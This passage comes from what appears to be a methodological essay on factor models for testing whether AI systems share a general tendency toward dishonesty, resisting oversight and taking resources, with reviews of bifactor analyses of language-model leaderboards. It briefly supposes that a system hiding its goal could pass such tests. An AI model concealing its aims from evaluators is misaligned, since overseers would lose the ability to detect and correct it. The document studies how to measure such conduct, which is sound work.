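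The honesty group factor now measures how honest a system is compared with what its restraint would predict. Suppose a system's restraint is two standard deviations above average, which predicts honesty 0.9 above average. If its honesty is only 0.5 above average, its score on S₁ is negative even though it is more honest than most systems. Eid (2020), in *Multi-Faceted Constructs in Abnormal Psychology*, recommends reporting both kinds of score for this reason.

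The laboratory could instead have used honesty or oversight as the reference. All the versions below reproduce the same 36 correlations exactly.

| Reference group | General loading: honesty | General loading: oversight | General loading: resources | Correlation between remaining group factors | ECV | Omega-hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
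| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Oversight | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| None (ordinary bifactor model) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

With resources as the reference group, honesty and oversight still correlate at 0.56 after controlling for restraint, so restraint explains little of the link between them. With honesty as the reference group, the remaining correlation between oversight and resources is only 0.10, so honesty seems to explain nearly all of the link between them. Explained common variance (ECV) can be above or below 0.50 depending on which reference group the laboratory picks.

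Model fit can't show which group should be the reference. Heinrich and colleagues tried each of the three groups in the sadness data as the reference, and the CFI was 0.998 or 0.999 every time. They argue that the choice should be based only on theory. Once the reference is fixed, however, the general factor is stable. When they kept sadness as the reference and replaced the other two groups with early awakening and difficulty making decisions, scores on the old and new general factors correlated at 0.99.

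The (S−1) model also solves a problem with using the factors to predict something else, which is that models that disagree about which factors matter can both fit well. In *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018) used three kinds of intelligence test to predict the school grades of 219 people. An ordinary bifactor model with equal loadings fitted well when only the general factor was allowed to correlate with grades, and its correlation with mathematics grades was 0.57. The model also fitted well when only the group factors were allowed to correlate with grades, and their correlations with mathematics grades were between 0.45 and 0.57. Researchers could therefore have reported whichever version supported their view.

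The laboratory would face the same ambiguity if it asked whether G predicts a clean record in real use. Suppose that record correlates at 0.22 with each honesty test, 0.17 with each oversight test and 0.12 with each resource test. The record could correlate at 0.3 with G and not at all with the group factors, or at 0.62, 0.29 and 0.17 with the three group factors and not at all with G. The data cannot distinguish these cases because the tests within each group have identical loadings, which leaves three equations for four unknown correlations. The (S−1) model has one factor fewer, so it gives a single answer, but that answer depends on which group of tests is the reference. In Eid and colleagues' data, verbal analogies improved the prediction of English grades from number series, but number series did not significantly improve the prediction from verbal analogies.

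### Replies from defenders of the ordinary model

Petras's 2024 dissertation, *Hierarchically structured factor models*, which includes work with Thorsten Meiser, offers a simpler explanation for weak group factors. Researchers often fit bifactor models to questionnaires designed with a different factor model in mind. The designers typically kept questions that measured the overall trait well, and had no reason to check whether a question also measured something specific to its group. Petras and Meiser examined 28 published bifactor models flagged in the 2017 review and found that about a quarter of the questions had a general loading above 0.5 and a group loading between −0.2 and 0.2.

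On this account, the solution is better tests. Petras recommends that the squared loadings on a group factor sum to more than 1. In the laboratory's ordinary bifactor model, they sum to 0.36 for honesty, 0.98 for oversight and 1.44 for resources. The laboratory therefore needs more honesty tests, or honesty tests that correlate more strongly with each other after accounting for G.

Petras and Meiser also simulated the ordinary and (S−1) models under 300 conditions. Both versions failed to converge in 8 to 10 percent of runs, and they detected group factors about equally well. This is good evidence that leaving out a group factor doesn't fix weak measurement. It is weaker evidence against the interchangeability argument, because every test in the simulations had the same general loading, while the argument is mainly about groups that relate unequally to the general factor.

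The ordinary model and the (S−1) model with correlated group factors can fit the same data equally well, which is more troubling for both sides. In the laboratory's ordinary model, the resource tests have a group factor, and the honesty and oversight group factors are uncorrelated. The (S−1) model has no resource group factor, and its honesty and oversight group factors correlate at 0.56. Both models fit perfectly, so the laboratory can't claim either as a finding. Petras suggests estimating several versions to see which conclusions hold in all of them.

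Petras also questions whether the (S−1) group factors are as pure as Eid's interpretation implies. In the laboratory's case, if the ordinary bifactor model is correct, the (S−1) honesty factor correlates at −0.44 with the resource group factor. A system that is restrained for a reason specific to resources will look less honest than expected, because its restraint raises its predicted honesty.

The most basic objection to the (S−1) model is that it measures how well restraint predicts honesty and oversight, not whether one goal lies behind all three. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no overarching factor, but answer that an ordinary model with a vanished group factor doesn't have one either. They add that researchers who choose the reference deliberately at least know what they are measuring. Petras agrees that the (S−1) model is easier to interpret when researchers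 have hand-picked the groups.

### Which kind of group an AI battery contains

Petrova and Burden chose their headings, such as honesty, corrigibility and scheming, by hand. OpenAI's 33 evaluations can't be a random sample of alignment tests either, because nobody has a list of all possible kinds to draw from. General factors from these batteries are therefore open to Thurstone's objection that the choice of tests is arbitrary.

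The problem has gone unnoticed in at least two studies of AI ability. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) fitted a bifactor model to 12 tests, with a group factor only for those involving knowledge, reading and writing. By Heinrich and colleagues' reasoning, the tests outside that group define the general factor, on which a mathematics score has the highest loading, 0.96. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks, includes a bifactor model that has no reference group and allows all the group factors to correlate with one another. Heinrich and colleagues consider this inadmissible, because group factors that still correlate suggest that the general factor has not captured everything the groups share.

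A laboratory could make a battery's groups interchangeable by grouping tests by situation instead of by trait. For example, it could list several hundred workplaces that use AI agents, draw twelve at random and run three tests of resource-taking in each. G would then be a system's average tendency to take resources across workplaces, and another random draw should measure the same thing. An ordinary bifactor model would suit this battery, but it would show only that a system takes resources consistently, not whether honesty and acceptance of oversight vary with resource-taking.

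For hand-picked traits, Eid recommends starting with the correlated-factors model and moving to an (S−1) model if theory singles out one group or if one group is of special interest. A hypothesis about gaining influence might single out resource-taking, and the laboratory should commit to that choice before seeing the results. If no group stands out, Eid suggests measuring the general factor directly. The laboratory could add tests in which systems choose between gaining influence and something else, use those as the reference, and check whether dishonesty, resistance to oversight and resource-taking all depend on the factor they define. However, a system that hides its goal might pass these tests, and even a well-defined factor might not be a goal. If the laboratory can't devise a direct measure, Eid advises keeping the correlated-factors model and reporting separate scores for each system.

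## Checks that correct for the bias

To tell whether its battery has a general factor, a laboratory needs evidence beyond which factor model fits best. Statisticians have proposed several checks, some of which a laboratory can run before testing any systems, while others need hundreds of systems.

### Fitting propensity

Fitting propensity is a factor model's ability to fit many kinds of data well, including meaningless data. A model with high fitting propensity would probably have fit any battery, so a good fit to this one means little. AIC and BIC correct for this only by counting parameters (the loadings and other numbers the model estimates), but the arrangement of the parameters also affects fitting propensity. Kristopher Preacher, who brought the idea to this field in 2006, fitted two models with 11 parameters each to 10,000 random correlation matrices. In one model, a common factor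 influenced all the measurements, and in the other, each measurement influenced the next. The factor model fit well far more often (recounted in Suh, Bonifay and Cai, 2025, *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach*).

Falk and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Parsimony in Model Selection*, describe the procedure in five steps and provide software for it:

1. Define the factor models.
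2. Generate a large number of random correlation matrices.
3. Fit every factor model to every matrix.
4. Record how well each one fits.
5. Compare the results, for example by the share of matrices that each factor model fits to a given standard.

The procedure requires the number of tests and their grouping, but no scores. The laboratory can use the output to judge how much weight a good fit will deserve.

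In 2017, Wes Bonifay and Li Cai applied the procedure to 1,000 random datasets of answers to seven yes-or-no questions. They compared four models with 20 parameters each and a one-factor model with 21. An exploratory two-factor model, which lets almost every question load on both factors, met a fixed standard of fit on 79 percent of the datasets. A bifactor model met it on 64 percent, and two models that sort people into types met it on about 5 percent each. The one-factor model met it on 2 percent, even though it had the most parameters.

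Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, extended this work to continuous scores. They fitted seven factor models to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 tests, and compared only models with the same number of parameters. Three were bifactor models with 48 parameters each:

| Group factors | Pairs of tests that share a group, out of 120 | Random matrices fitted |
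|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 41.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 18 | 29.6% |

A group factor can absorb any leftover correlation between two tests in its group. Larger groups contain more pairs, so a bifactor model with fewer, larger groups can absorb more noise. Analysts who use fit to choose the number of group factors therefore tend to choose too few. In the laboratory's nine-test battery, 9 of the 36 pairs share a group (25 percent). Adding the three sabotage tests lowers this to 12 of 66 pairs (18 percent).

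An exploratory two-factor model fit 43.5 percent of the matrices, and a bifactor model with the same number of parameters fit 31.4 percent. But the bifactor model also fit 6.8 percent that the exploratory model didn't, a result that Bonifay and colleagues find worrying for a model that is supposed to test a theory. A correlated-factors model and a bifactor-(S−1) model, with 42 parameters each, fit nearly equal shares of the matrices, so researchers can compare the fit of these two fairly.

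By contrast, Bader and Moshagen found in a separate 2022 study of three million random correlation matrices that the bifactor model was no more flexible than its larger number of parameters would explain. They concluded that RMSEA and TLI correct for that number well enough. Bonifay and colleagues object that the study included only matrices with all-positive correlations and excluded every matrix on which any of the models failed to converge. In one part of the study, excluding those non-converging cases removed 33 percent of the matrices for nine tests and 78 percent for thirty.

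The objection about positive correlations is weaker for a goal hypothesis, which predicts positive correlations once all the tests are scored in the same direction. A laboratory should run the procedure on both kinds of matrix, which the software allows. Bonifay and colleagues also leave out the comparison the laboratory most needs. An ordinary bifactor model of the laboratory's nine tests has six more parameters than the correlated-factors model, so comparing models with equal numbers of parameters can't show whether the usual penalty for the extra six is large enough.

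Fitting propensity has a more basic limit as a correction. In the simulations of the bias, the bifactor model won because of cross-loadings and residual links, which are real patterns in the data. Fitting a factor model to random matrices doesn't show how it responds to those patterns.

### Discarding contaminated tests

In one of the laboratory's oversight tests, systems report their own mistakes, and the test also measures honesty a little. Yang and colleagues propose finding and discarding such tests before comparing the higher-order and bifactor models. They call a test pure if it depends on only one group-level factor and is not otherwise linked to any other test.

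The correlations can reveal impure tests. The products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are equal when four tests depend on one factor, and also when three of them are pure measures of the same trait and the fourth measures something else. For three honesty tests and an ordinary oversight test, each product is 0.64 × 0.40 = 0.26. For the three oversight tests and an honesty test, the products are 0.36, 0.30 and 0.30, so the oversight tests are not all pure measures of one trait. These equalities are called rank constraints because each one means that a two-by-two block of the correlation matrix has rank one (one row is a multiple of the other).

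The procedure has four steps:

1. An algorithm called Find One Factor Clusters (FOFC) searches for sets of tests in which all such products are equal, apart from sampling error. It leaves out any test that fits in no set.
2. The analyst returns the remaining tests to the groups chosen in advance.
3. The analyst fits the higher-order and bifactor models to these tests and accepts the one with the lower BIC.
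4. If too few tests remain, the analyst rejects the higher-order model. Yang and colleagues leave it to the researcher to decide how many is too few.

They tried this on their simulated higher-order data, with residual links of 0.3 to 0.4 between tests in the same group. BIC favored the bifactor model before purification and the correct higher-order model afterward, although the higher-order model's advantage shrank toward zero as the number of links increased. After purification, the chi-square difference test also stopped favoring the bifactor model, even with 20 links.

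FOFC discards tests too readily. When few tests were impure, a very large share of those it removed were clean. It works best when contamination is concentrated in a few tests. A battery therefore needs spare tests. The laboratory has only three oversight tests, and FOFC would discard all three because they don't form a pure set. With six oversight tests, it could drop the bad one and keep the rest.

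All the simulated data had a higher-order structure, so the results also don't show what happens when the bifactor model is correct. Suppose G affects one oversight test directly, as in the second laboratory's battery. That test breaks the same equality, with products of 0.34 and 0.30, so FOFC would discard it too. The remaining tests would then favor the higher-order model, because the procedure had removed the evidence against it. Yang and colleagues mention a companion algorithm that looks for pure bifactor groups, but they don't test it. Until someone does, a laboratory should read every discarded test and decide whether a cross-loading plausibly explains why it was discarded.

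Purification doesn't help decide between a general factor and a set of correlated traits either. The same tests are pure under the higher-order and correlated-factors models, so the laboratory still needs four groups to compare the models.

### Equivalence tests

Two factor models are equivalent if they imply the same correlations, in which case no amount of data can tell them apart. To test for equivalence, an analyst chooses loadings for a rival model, calculates the correlation matrix it implies, and fits the bifactor model to that matrix. The matrix contains no sampling error, so any misfit comes from a difference between the models.

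The laboratory could have done this before it tested any systems. It would have learned that the bifactor model fits its three correlated traits perfectly, and that it needed a fourth kind of test.

An equivalence test also shows how many systems a battery will need. The earlier twelve-test battery had two pairs of closely correlated factors that no single general factor could explain. The bifactor model's misfit adds about 0.28 to chi-square for every system tested. With 24 systems, that adds only about 7, too little to notice when chi-square would be about 42 even for a correct bifactor model. With about 100 systems, the chi-square test would reject the bifactor model four times out of five. Most real patterns would be less extreme and would need more systems.

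Greene and colleagues ran equivalence tests on their correlated-factors models of psychiatric symptoms. Once they added a cross-loading or a residual link, the bifactor model could no longer reproduce the correlations exactly, though it came closest with the cross-loading. AIC and BIC then favored the correct model in every condition, by 14 to 292 points. This was possible because the correct model included the added cross-loading or residual link, unlike the one in their main simulations.

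A laboratory can do the same by adding any cross-loadings it suspects to the rival models. Suppose it adds honesty's loading on the mistake-reporting test to the higher-order model. With 500 systems, the expected chi-square is 23, compared with about 18 for the bifactor model. The higher-order model has 13 estimated parameters and the bifactor model has 18, so their AIC values are 49 and 54, and AIC favors the higher-order model. Without the cross-loading, AIC favored the bifactor model by about 10 points.

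The laboratory has to choose the cross-loadings by reading the tests, not by searching for whatever improves the fit, because an analyst who can add loadings freely can make any rival model fit best. Yang and colleagues warn that adding the extra parameters that software suggests often leads away from the true model, because one early mistake affects every later suggestion.

### Simulated cutoffs

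The usual cutoffs for fit indices, such as a CFI above 0.95, don't suit every battery. Greene and colleagues, citing work by McNeish and Wolf, point out that suitable cutoffs depend on the size of the loadings, the complexity of the factor model and the kind of error it contains. Factor models even tend to fit worse when the tests measure their factors well. A laboratory can instead calculate a cutoff for its own battery:

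1. Fit a rival model, such as the higher-order model, to the real table of scores.
2. Use the fitted rival to simulate several thousand tables with the same number of systems.
3. Fit the rival and the bifactor model to each table, and record how much the bifactor model reduces chi-square.
4. Take as the cutoff the reduction that only 5 percent of simulated tables exceed.

If the reduction in the real table is larger than the cutoff, the rival model is unlikely to have produced it. The cutoff depends on which rival the laboratory simulates. For the nine-test battery and a pure higher-order model, it is 12.6. If the higher-order model has the cross-loading of 0.2 in the mistake-reporting test and the laboratory has 500 systems, it is about 38. A reduction of 25 would be strong evidence for the bifactor model under the first cutoff but unremarkable under the second. The laboratory should therefore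 simulate the most damaging complication it considers plausible.

The same simulations can produce cutoffs for ECV and omega-hierarchical by showing how large they become by chance. The laboratory simulates tables from a rival model with unrelated traits and records the ECV that the bifactor model gives for each table. But these cutoffs can't distinguish between equivalent models, because a rival model with three correlated traits will produce the same ECV as the bifactor model equivalent to it.

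### Replicating the loadings

A flexible factor model can easily fit a second sample well, but getting the same loadings again is hard. Greene and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the loadings in one sample and holding them fixed when fitting the model to another. A model that fitted noise in the first sample will fit the second badly.

For AI systems, the two samples would be two sets of systems, and all versions from one developer should go in the same set. Otherwise, the loadings could replicate only because both sets include nearly identical systems. Even with that precaution, the check is almost useless when there are few systems. Splitting 24 systems leaves 12 in each half, and with 12 systems, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.25. Differences in loadings between the halves would therefore be little evidence of whether the general factor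 is real.

Another check, which needs no second sample, is to drop one test at a time and see whether the general factor changes. If the factor is general, dropping one test shouldn't change it much. Ashley Watts and colleagues dropped each of 15 measures of mental illness in turn from a bifactor model and compared the resulting general factors. According to Greene and colleagues, the correlations between corresponding factors ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. The laboratory could do this with all its systems. It should also drop one kind of test at a time, because a general factor that depends on the three honesty tests isn't evidence of a goal that affects every kind of conduct.

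### Predicting held-out tests

A goal hypothesis should predict the results of tests that were not used to estimate the factor. Suppose the laboratory estimates G from its nine tests, then predicts that a new sabotage test will load 0.5 on G and zero on the existing group factors. The total of the nine scores correlates with G at 0.83, so it should correlate with the sabotage test at about 0.41.

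With 24 systems, a correlation must be at least 0.40 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the laboratory would detect this one only about half the time. With 13 systems, the threshold is 0.55. The check can work with tens of systems if the general factor is strong, or if the laboratory holds out several sabotage tests and averages their scores.

A positive result would rule out the possibility that G is only a summary of the first nine tests, but correlated traits could produce it too. The factor model also predicts that the sabotage test will correlate with each honesty, oversight and resource test in proportion to that test's general loading. These loadings are 0.72, 0.56 and 0.40, so the correlations should be 0.36, 0.28 and 0.20. There is no reason to expect this pattern from correlated traits. With 24 systems, each correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so confirming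 the pattern would take hundreds of systems.

### Outside criteria

If the general and group factors are different things, they should predict different outcomes. Greene and colleagues recommend checking whether the group factors improve the prediction of an outside variable beyond what the general factor predicts. The laboratory might expect G to predict how often systems exceed their permissions in real use, and the honesty group factor to predict how often they invent citations. It has to choose these outcomes before looking at the data, because with enough outcomes some will match the expected pattern by chance.

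The outcome measure also needs a different source from the battery scores. If one language model grades both the battery and the records of real use, its grading biases could make the two sets of scores correlate.

If G alone matters for exceeding permissions, the correlations with the honesty, oversight and resource tests should again follow the tests' general loadings. Correlations of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35 would contradict this idea, because the tests most closely related to G would predict the outcome worst. A matching pattern wouldn't confirm it, as the earlier example of a clean record in real use showed. To confirm it, the laboratory would need tests within a group whose general and group loadings aren't proportional, or a reference group chosen in advance.

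The weakest correlation in that example was 0.12, and a study needs about 540 systems to detect a correlation of that size four times out of five. A study of a few dozen systems would detect only a very strong relationship with an outside outcome.

### How many systems the checks need

The main obstacle with small tables is fitting the bifactor model at all. In Greene and colleagues' simulations of symptom counts, 15 percent of bifactor models failed to converge with 500 people, 5 percent with 1,000 and about 1 percent with 2,000. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of estimating a factor model, also requires more systems than tests, so Petrova and Burden's table would first need fewer tests. One option is to average its behaviors into twelve scores, three for each of four kinds of conduct.

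| Check | Systems needed |
|---|---|
| Fitting propensity | None |
| Equivalence test | None |
| Dropping one test or one kind of test | Tens, if there are fewer tests than systems |
| Predicting a held-out kind of test | Tens if the general factor is strong, hundreds for the exact pattern |
| Simulated cutoffs | Tens to calculate, usually hundreds to give a clear answer |
| Replicating frozen loadings | Hundreds |
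| Pure submodels | Hundreds |
| Outside criteria | Hundreds, unless the relationship is very strong |

FOFC has to detect small differences, which explains the entry for pure submodels. The products for the mistake-reporting test differ by 0.06. With 24 systems, that difference has a standard error of about 0.10, and detecting it reliably in a single comparison would take about 500 systems. A battery with 37 behaviors also has 198,135 sets of products to compare, so many would appear unequal by chance.

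Many tests of conduct consist of scenarios that a system either passes or fails. Checking fitting propensity for such data was difficult until recently, because the number of possible response patterns doubles with each scenario and exceeds a million for twenty. Suh and colleagues generate only the pass rates for single scenarios and pairs of scenarios, which takes 210 numbers for twenty scenarios. This makes the random-data check practical for longer tests. Item-level data would allow larger samples of scenarios but not of systems, so the number of systems still limits what the real data can show.

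### A protocol for a new battery

The order of the steps matters because a laboratory that has seen the scores can find a grouping, scoring direction or cutoff that supports its hypothesis.

1. Fix the design in advance. The laboratory writes down the goal hypothesis, the direction in which it will score each test, and the groups. It should have at least four kinds of conduct and, where possible, six tests of each so that it can afford to discard some. It reads the tests and lists the cross-loadings it expects. It also names the kind of test it will hold out, any outside criteria, and the results that would count for and against a general factor.
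2. Check the design before testing any systems. Equivalence tests show whether the battery could ever distinguish a general factor from correlated traits, and roughly how many systems this would take. A fitting-propensity analysis shows how much weight a good bifactor fit will deserve. If the answers are discouraging, the laboratory changes the battery at this stage.
3. Prepare the scores. The laboratory tests the systems, reverses the tests it said it would reverse, and calculates the correlations both with and without subtracting each developer's average. If there are more tests than systems, it combines tests within the groups it has already fixed.
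4. Fit all four factor models. The one-factor, correlated-factors, higher-order and bifactor models all go in the report, along with versions that include the listed cross-loadings. For each, the laboratory reports chi-square, degrees of freedom, CFI, RMSEA, AIC, BIC and all the loadings with their signs. It also reports any failure to converge.
5. Report the statistics with intervals. These are omega-hierarchical, ECV and the share for each group of tests. The bootstrap should resample whole developers, not single systems.
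6. Run the controls. The laboratory simulates cutoffs from its strongest rival model, drops each test and each kind of test in turn, and predicts the held-out tests. It can also refit the bifactor model with shuffled group labels, which shows how much of the fit depends on the groups being right. With hundreds of systems, it adds frozen loadings, pure submodels and outside criteria.
7. Decide by the rule from step 1.

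A reasonable rule has four outcomes. If the correlated-factors model clearly fits better than both models with a general factor, a single general factor doesn't explain the battery, and the laboratory reports separate scores. If the higher-order model with its listed cross-loadings fits as well as the bifactor model, a general factor may exist, but there is no evidence that it acts on the tests directly. The laboratory can claim a dominant general factor if every kind of test loads on it in the predicted direction, the interval for ECV stays above 0.50, and the factor predicts the held-out tests. These results should also hold among systems from the same developer. Otherwise the result is undecided, as it usually will be for a battery with a few dozen systems.

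## Bifactor models fitted to language-model capability tests

Most of these checks need hundreds of systems, but the largest table of safety scores described so far has 134. Public leaderboards of ability tests list thousands of systems, and researchers have fitted bifactor models to their scores. These models concern capabilities rather than goals, but they show how the factor models behave on real AI data.

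### A dominant factor among 591 systems

For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 systems in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI systems. Many of the systems were near copies of one another, so the researchers removed redundant ones, including systems of the same size with similar names, which left 591. The results were much the same in two larger samples with looser filters, although filtering by name can't detect modified copies that developers have renamed.

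Ilić and Gignac planned to fit a higher-order model to 12 tests in four groups of three: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. They took the groups from a theory of human intelligence. The model failed because two of the four group-level factors had negative residual variance.

The correlations suggest why. Hellaswag, a sentence-completion test in the reasoning group, correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, a test in the reading group. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, both made up of mathematics problems. Groups that make sense for people did not fit these systems, and a laboratory that sorts tests of AI behavior by human traits could make the same mistake.

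Ilić and Gignac then fitted a bifactor model with one group factor, shared by the reading and knowledge tests. They also let the unique parts of three pairs of tests correlate. They added two of these correlations because the tests in each pair correlated at 0.95 or more, and the third because the software suggested it. This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. The RMSEA was above their limit of 0.08, but they accepted the model because its SRMR was only 0.025. Since they built the model after seeing the data and tested it on the same systems, its good fit doesn't confirm it.

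The general factor was very strong. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. The general loadings averaged 0.81, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the total variance, which includes unique variance. The ECV excludes unique variance and is about 0.8, estimated from the average loadings.

Ilić and Gignac report an omega-hierarchical (the general factor's share of the variance of the total score) of 0.94, but their other figures imply a lower value. With an average correlation of 0.73, the total of 12 standardized scores has a variance of about 12 + 132 × 0.73 = 108. The squared general loadings sum to 7.87, so the loadings sum to at most √(12 × 7.87) = 9.7. Omega-hierarchical is therefore at most 9.7² / 108 = 0.87. The reported value may refer to a total of raw percentages, or its denominator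 may omit some variance. Either value, together with an explained common variance (ECV) of about 0.8, meets the strictest published cutoffs for a dominant factor.

The factor is strong partly because the tests are precise. An AI system can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and the median reliability of the 12 tests was 0.97. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The battery was also narrow, because every test used only text.

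### Six factor models on one leaderboard

Michael Hardy and colleagues compared several factor models in *AI Cartography*, using 4,287 systems that developers had submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks, and "soft" reasoning, in which a system combines several pieces of information without strict logic.

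Hardy and colleagues treated each question as a test and each benchmark as a group. The six benchmarks have more than 20,000 questions, too many for one factor model, so they drew a small random sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted all the factor models to the sample, and repeated this 400 times. Because each answer is either right or wrong, they used a type of correlation that estimates how strongly the underlying tendencies to answer two questions correctly are related.

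The comparison covered the four standard factor models and two others. One is the independent-factors model, which gives each benchmark its own factor and sets all correlations between the factors to zero. People assume this model when they treat six benchmark scores as six separate abilities. The other is a bifactor model whose group factors may correlate.

| Factor model | Median CFI | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
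|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One-factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Correlated-factors | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Higher-order | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

AUC is the chance that a factor model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The bifactor model fitted better than the higher-order model, and likelihood-ratio tests favored it over every simpler model in all samples. But with about 3,000 systems in each fit, small cross-loadings alone could have produced this result. None of the factor models came close to the usual CFI cutoff of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues reply that statisticians set such cutoffs using a few hundred people and fewer than 30 test items.

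The results for held-out answers don't clearly favor a general factor either. The bifactor model had the highest AUC, but the independent-factors model came within 0.01 of it, even though it has no general factor and reproduced the correlations worst. Apparently, a system's mathematical ability alone predicts its answers to mathematics questions almost as well as the bifactor model does. The correlated-factors model had an AUC of 0.55, which is odd because the independent-factors model is a special case of it and predicted far better. The way the software estimated the factor scores may explain this.

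Comparing the higher-order and correlated-factors models gives better evidence for a general factor. With six groups, the higher-order model has to explain 15 correlations between factors with only six second-order loadings, so it could easily have fit poorly. Its median CFI matched that of the correlated-factors model to two decimal places. A formal comparison still favored the correlated-factors model in 91 percent of the samples, but with thousands of systems even a trivial difference is detectable. One general factor therefore explains most of what the six benchmarks have in common.

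Some of the group factors captured little beyond G. The reliability of the estimated scores was 0.85 for G, 0.68 for the instruction-following factor and 0.62 for the mathematics factor, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. A system's score on the science factor, for example, gives very little information about whether it is better at science than its general ability would predict.

### Refitting with shuffled labels

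Hardy and colleagues also tested whether the bifactor model's good fit depended on having the right groups. For each sample of questions, they

1. fitted the factor models with every question assigned to its real benchmark;
2. shuffled the benchmark labels among the questions, keeping the number of questions per label the same;
3. fitted the factor models again with the shuffled labels;
4. recorded how much the fit worsened, and averaged the change over the samples.

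Shuffling the labels should hurt the fit if the groups matter, but make little difference if the factor model fits well mainly because it is flexible. The one-factor model ignores the labels, so its fit is a natural baseline. These CFI values are averages from a regression, so they differ from the medians above.

| Factor model | CFI, real labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Share of gain over one-factor model that survives |
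|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor | 0.760 | 0.760 | |
| Higher-order | 0.803 | 0.778 | 42% |
| Correlated-factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 43% |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 45% |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.886 | 0.869 | 87% |

The bifactor model's CFI is 0.083 higher than the one-factor model's when questions are grouped by benchmark and 0.037 higher when they are grouped at random, so nearly half of the improvement does not depend on which benchmark a question came from. A bifactor model with random groups fits almost as well as a higher-order model with the real groups (CFI of 0.797 against 0.803). The bifactor model with correlated group factors fits best, but it keeps 87 percent of its gain when the groups are random.

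Some of the gain that remains after shuffling the benchmark labels reflects real links between questions. Some questions with the same shuffled label still come from the same benchmark, about one pair in six if the sample draws equally from all six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues also found links between questions from different benchmarks, perhaps because some systems handle certain answer formats badly. A random group can absorb some of these links. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain what the questions share besides G.

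Shuffling the question labels can't test the general factor, because every question depends on G whatever its label. A laboratory that ran this control on a behavioral battery would learn whether its honesty, oversight and resource tests form real groups, but not whether they share a general factor.

### The general factor and system size

Larger systems scored higher on G in both studies. Ilić and Gignac measured size by the number of weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. Among the 577 systems in their size analysis, the number of weights correlated with G at 0.54 and with the reading and knowledge factor at only 0.11. Most of the gain in G came below about 10 billion weights.

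Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of a system's size on each factor, controlling for how developers had fine-tuned the system and who had submitted it. A system with ten times as many weights scored 1.05 units higher on G, roughly one standard deviation. The difference was 0.52 for the general-knowledge factor and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five. The estimate for G was much more stable than the others.

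G mostly followed system size, but the instruction-following group factor depended on training. Systems tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 higher on that factor than other systems and 1.03 lower on the soft-reasoning factor. These comparisons are observational, and the information developers supply about their systems isn't always accurate.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is a proxy for model size. Kearns ran an exploratory factor analysis on 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from its benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. One of the five factors accounted for 72 percent of the common variance. The logarithm of a model's size explained 47 percent of the variation in scores on that factor.

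Kearns then added size to the factor model as a cause of each ability and transformed the scores to allow for their limits, since a system that guesses still gets some answers right and no system can score above 100 percent. With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance.

Size can't be the explanation, though, because the transformation alone gave almost the same result (41, 37 and 14 percent). The dominant factor in the untransformed scores seems to have come partly from fitting straight lines to scores that level off at the top and bottom. A laboratory whose conduct scores are percentages should therefore check whether its general factor remains after such a transformation.

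Model size explains some of what the tasks have in common. When Kearns removed its effect from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation is still large, but other influences that raise all the scores together, such as better training data, could account for some of it.

Many of the leaderboard's entries are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base systems. Hardy and colleagues allowed for clusters of related entries when they estimated the effect of size, but not when they compared the six factor models. Some of the general factor in that comparison could therefore also reflect differences between families of systems, like the differences between schools in Strauss and Preacher's data.

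### A factor that changes with time and tests

David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026) examines whether the general factor stays the same as AI develops. It covers 39 major systems released between February 2019 and December 2025, and uses principal component analysis instead of a bifactor model. Among the 19 systems with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance in scores.

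Later systems are better at nearly everything, so release date alone could produce much of this. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed the residuals, which show whether a system did better or worse than expected for its date. The share fell to 77 percent. Systems that score above the trend on one benchmark still tend to score above it on the others.

Krakauer also divided the systems into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four benchmarks. The last column gives the share that random data would exceed only 5 percent of the time, calculated from Krakauer's shuffled scores.

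| Period | Systems | First-component share | Share expected from noise (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | |

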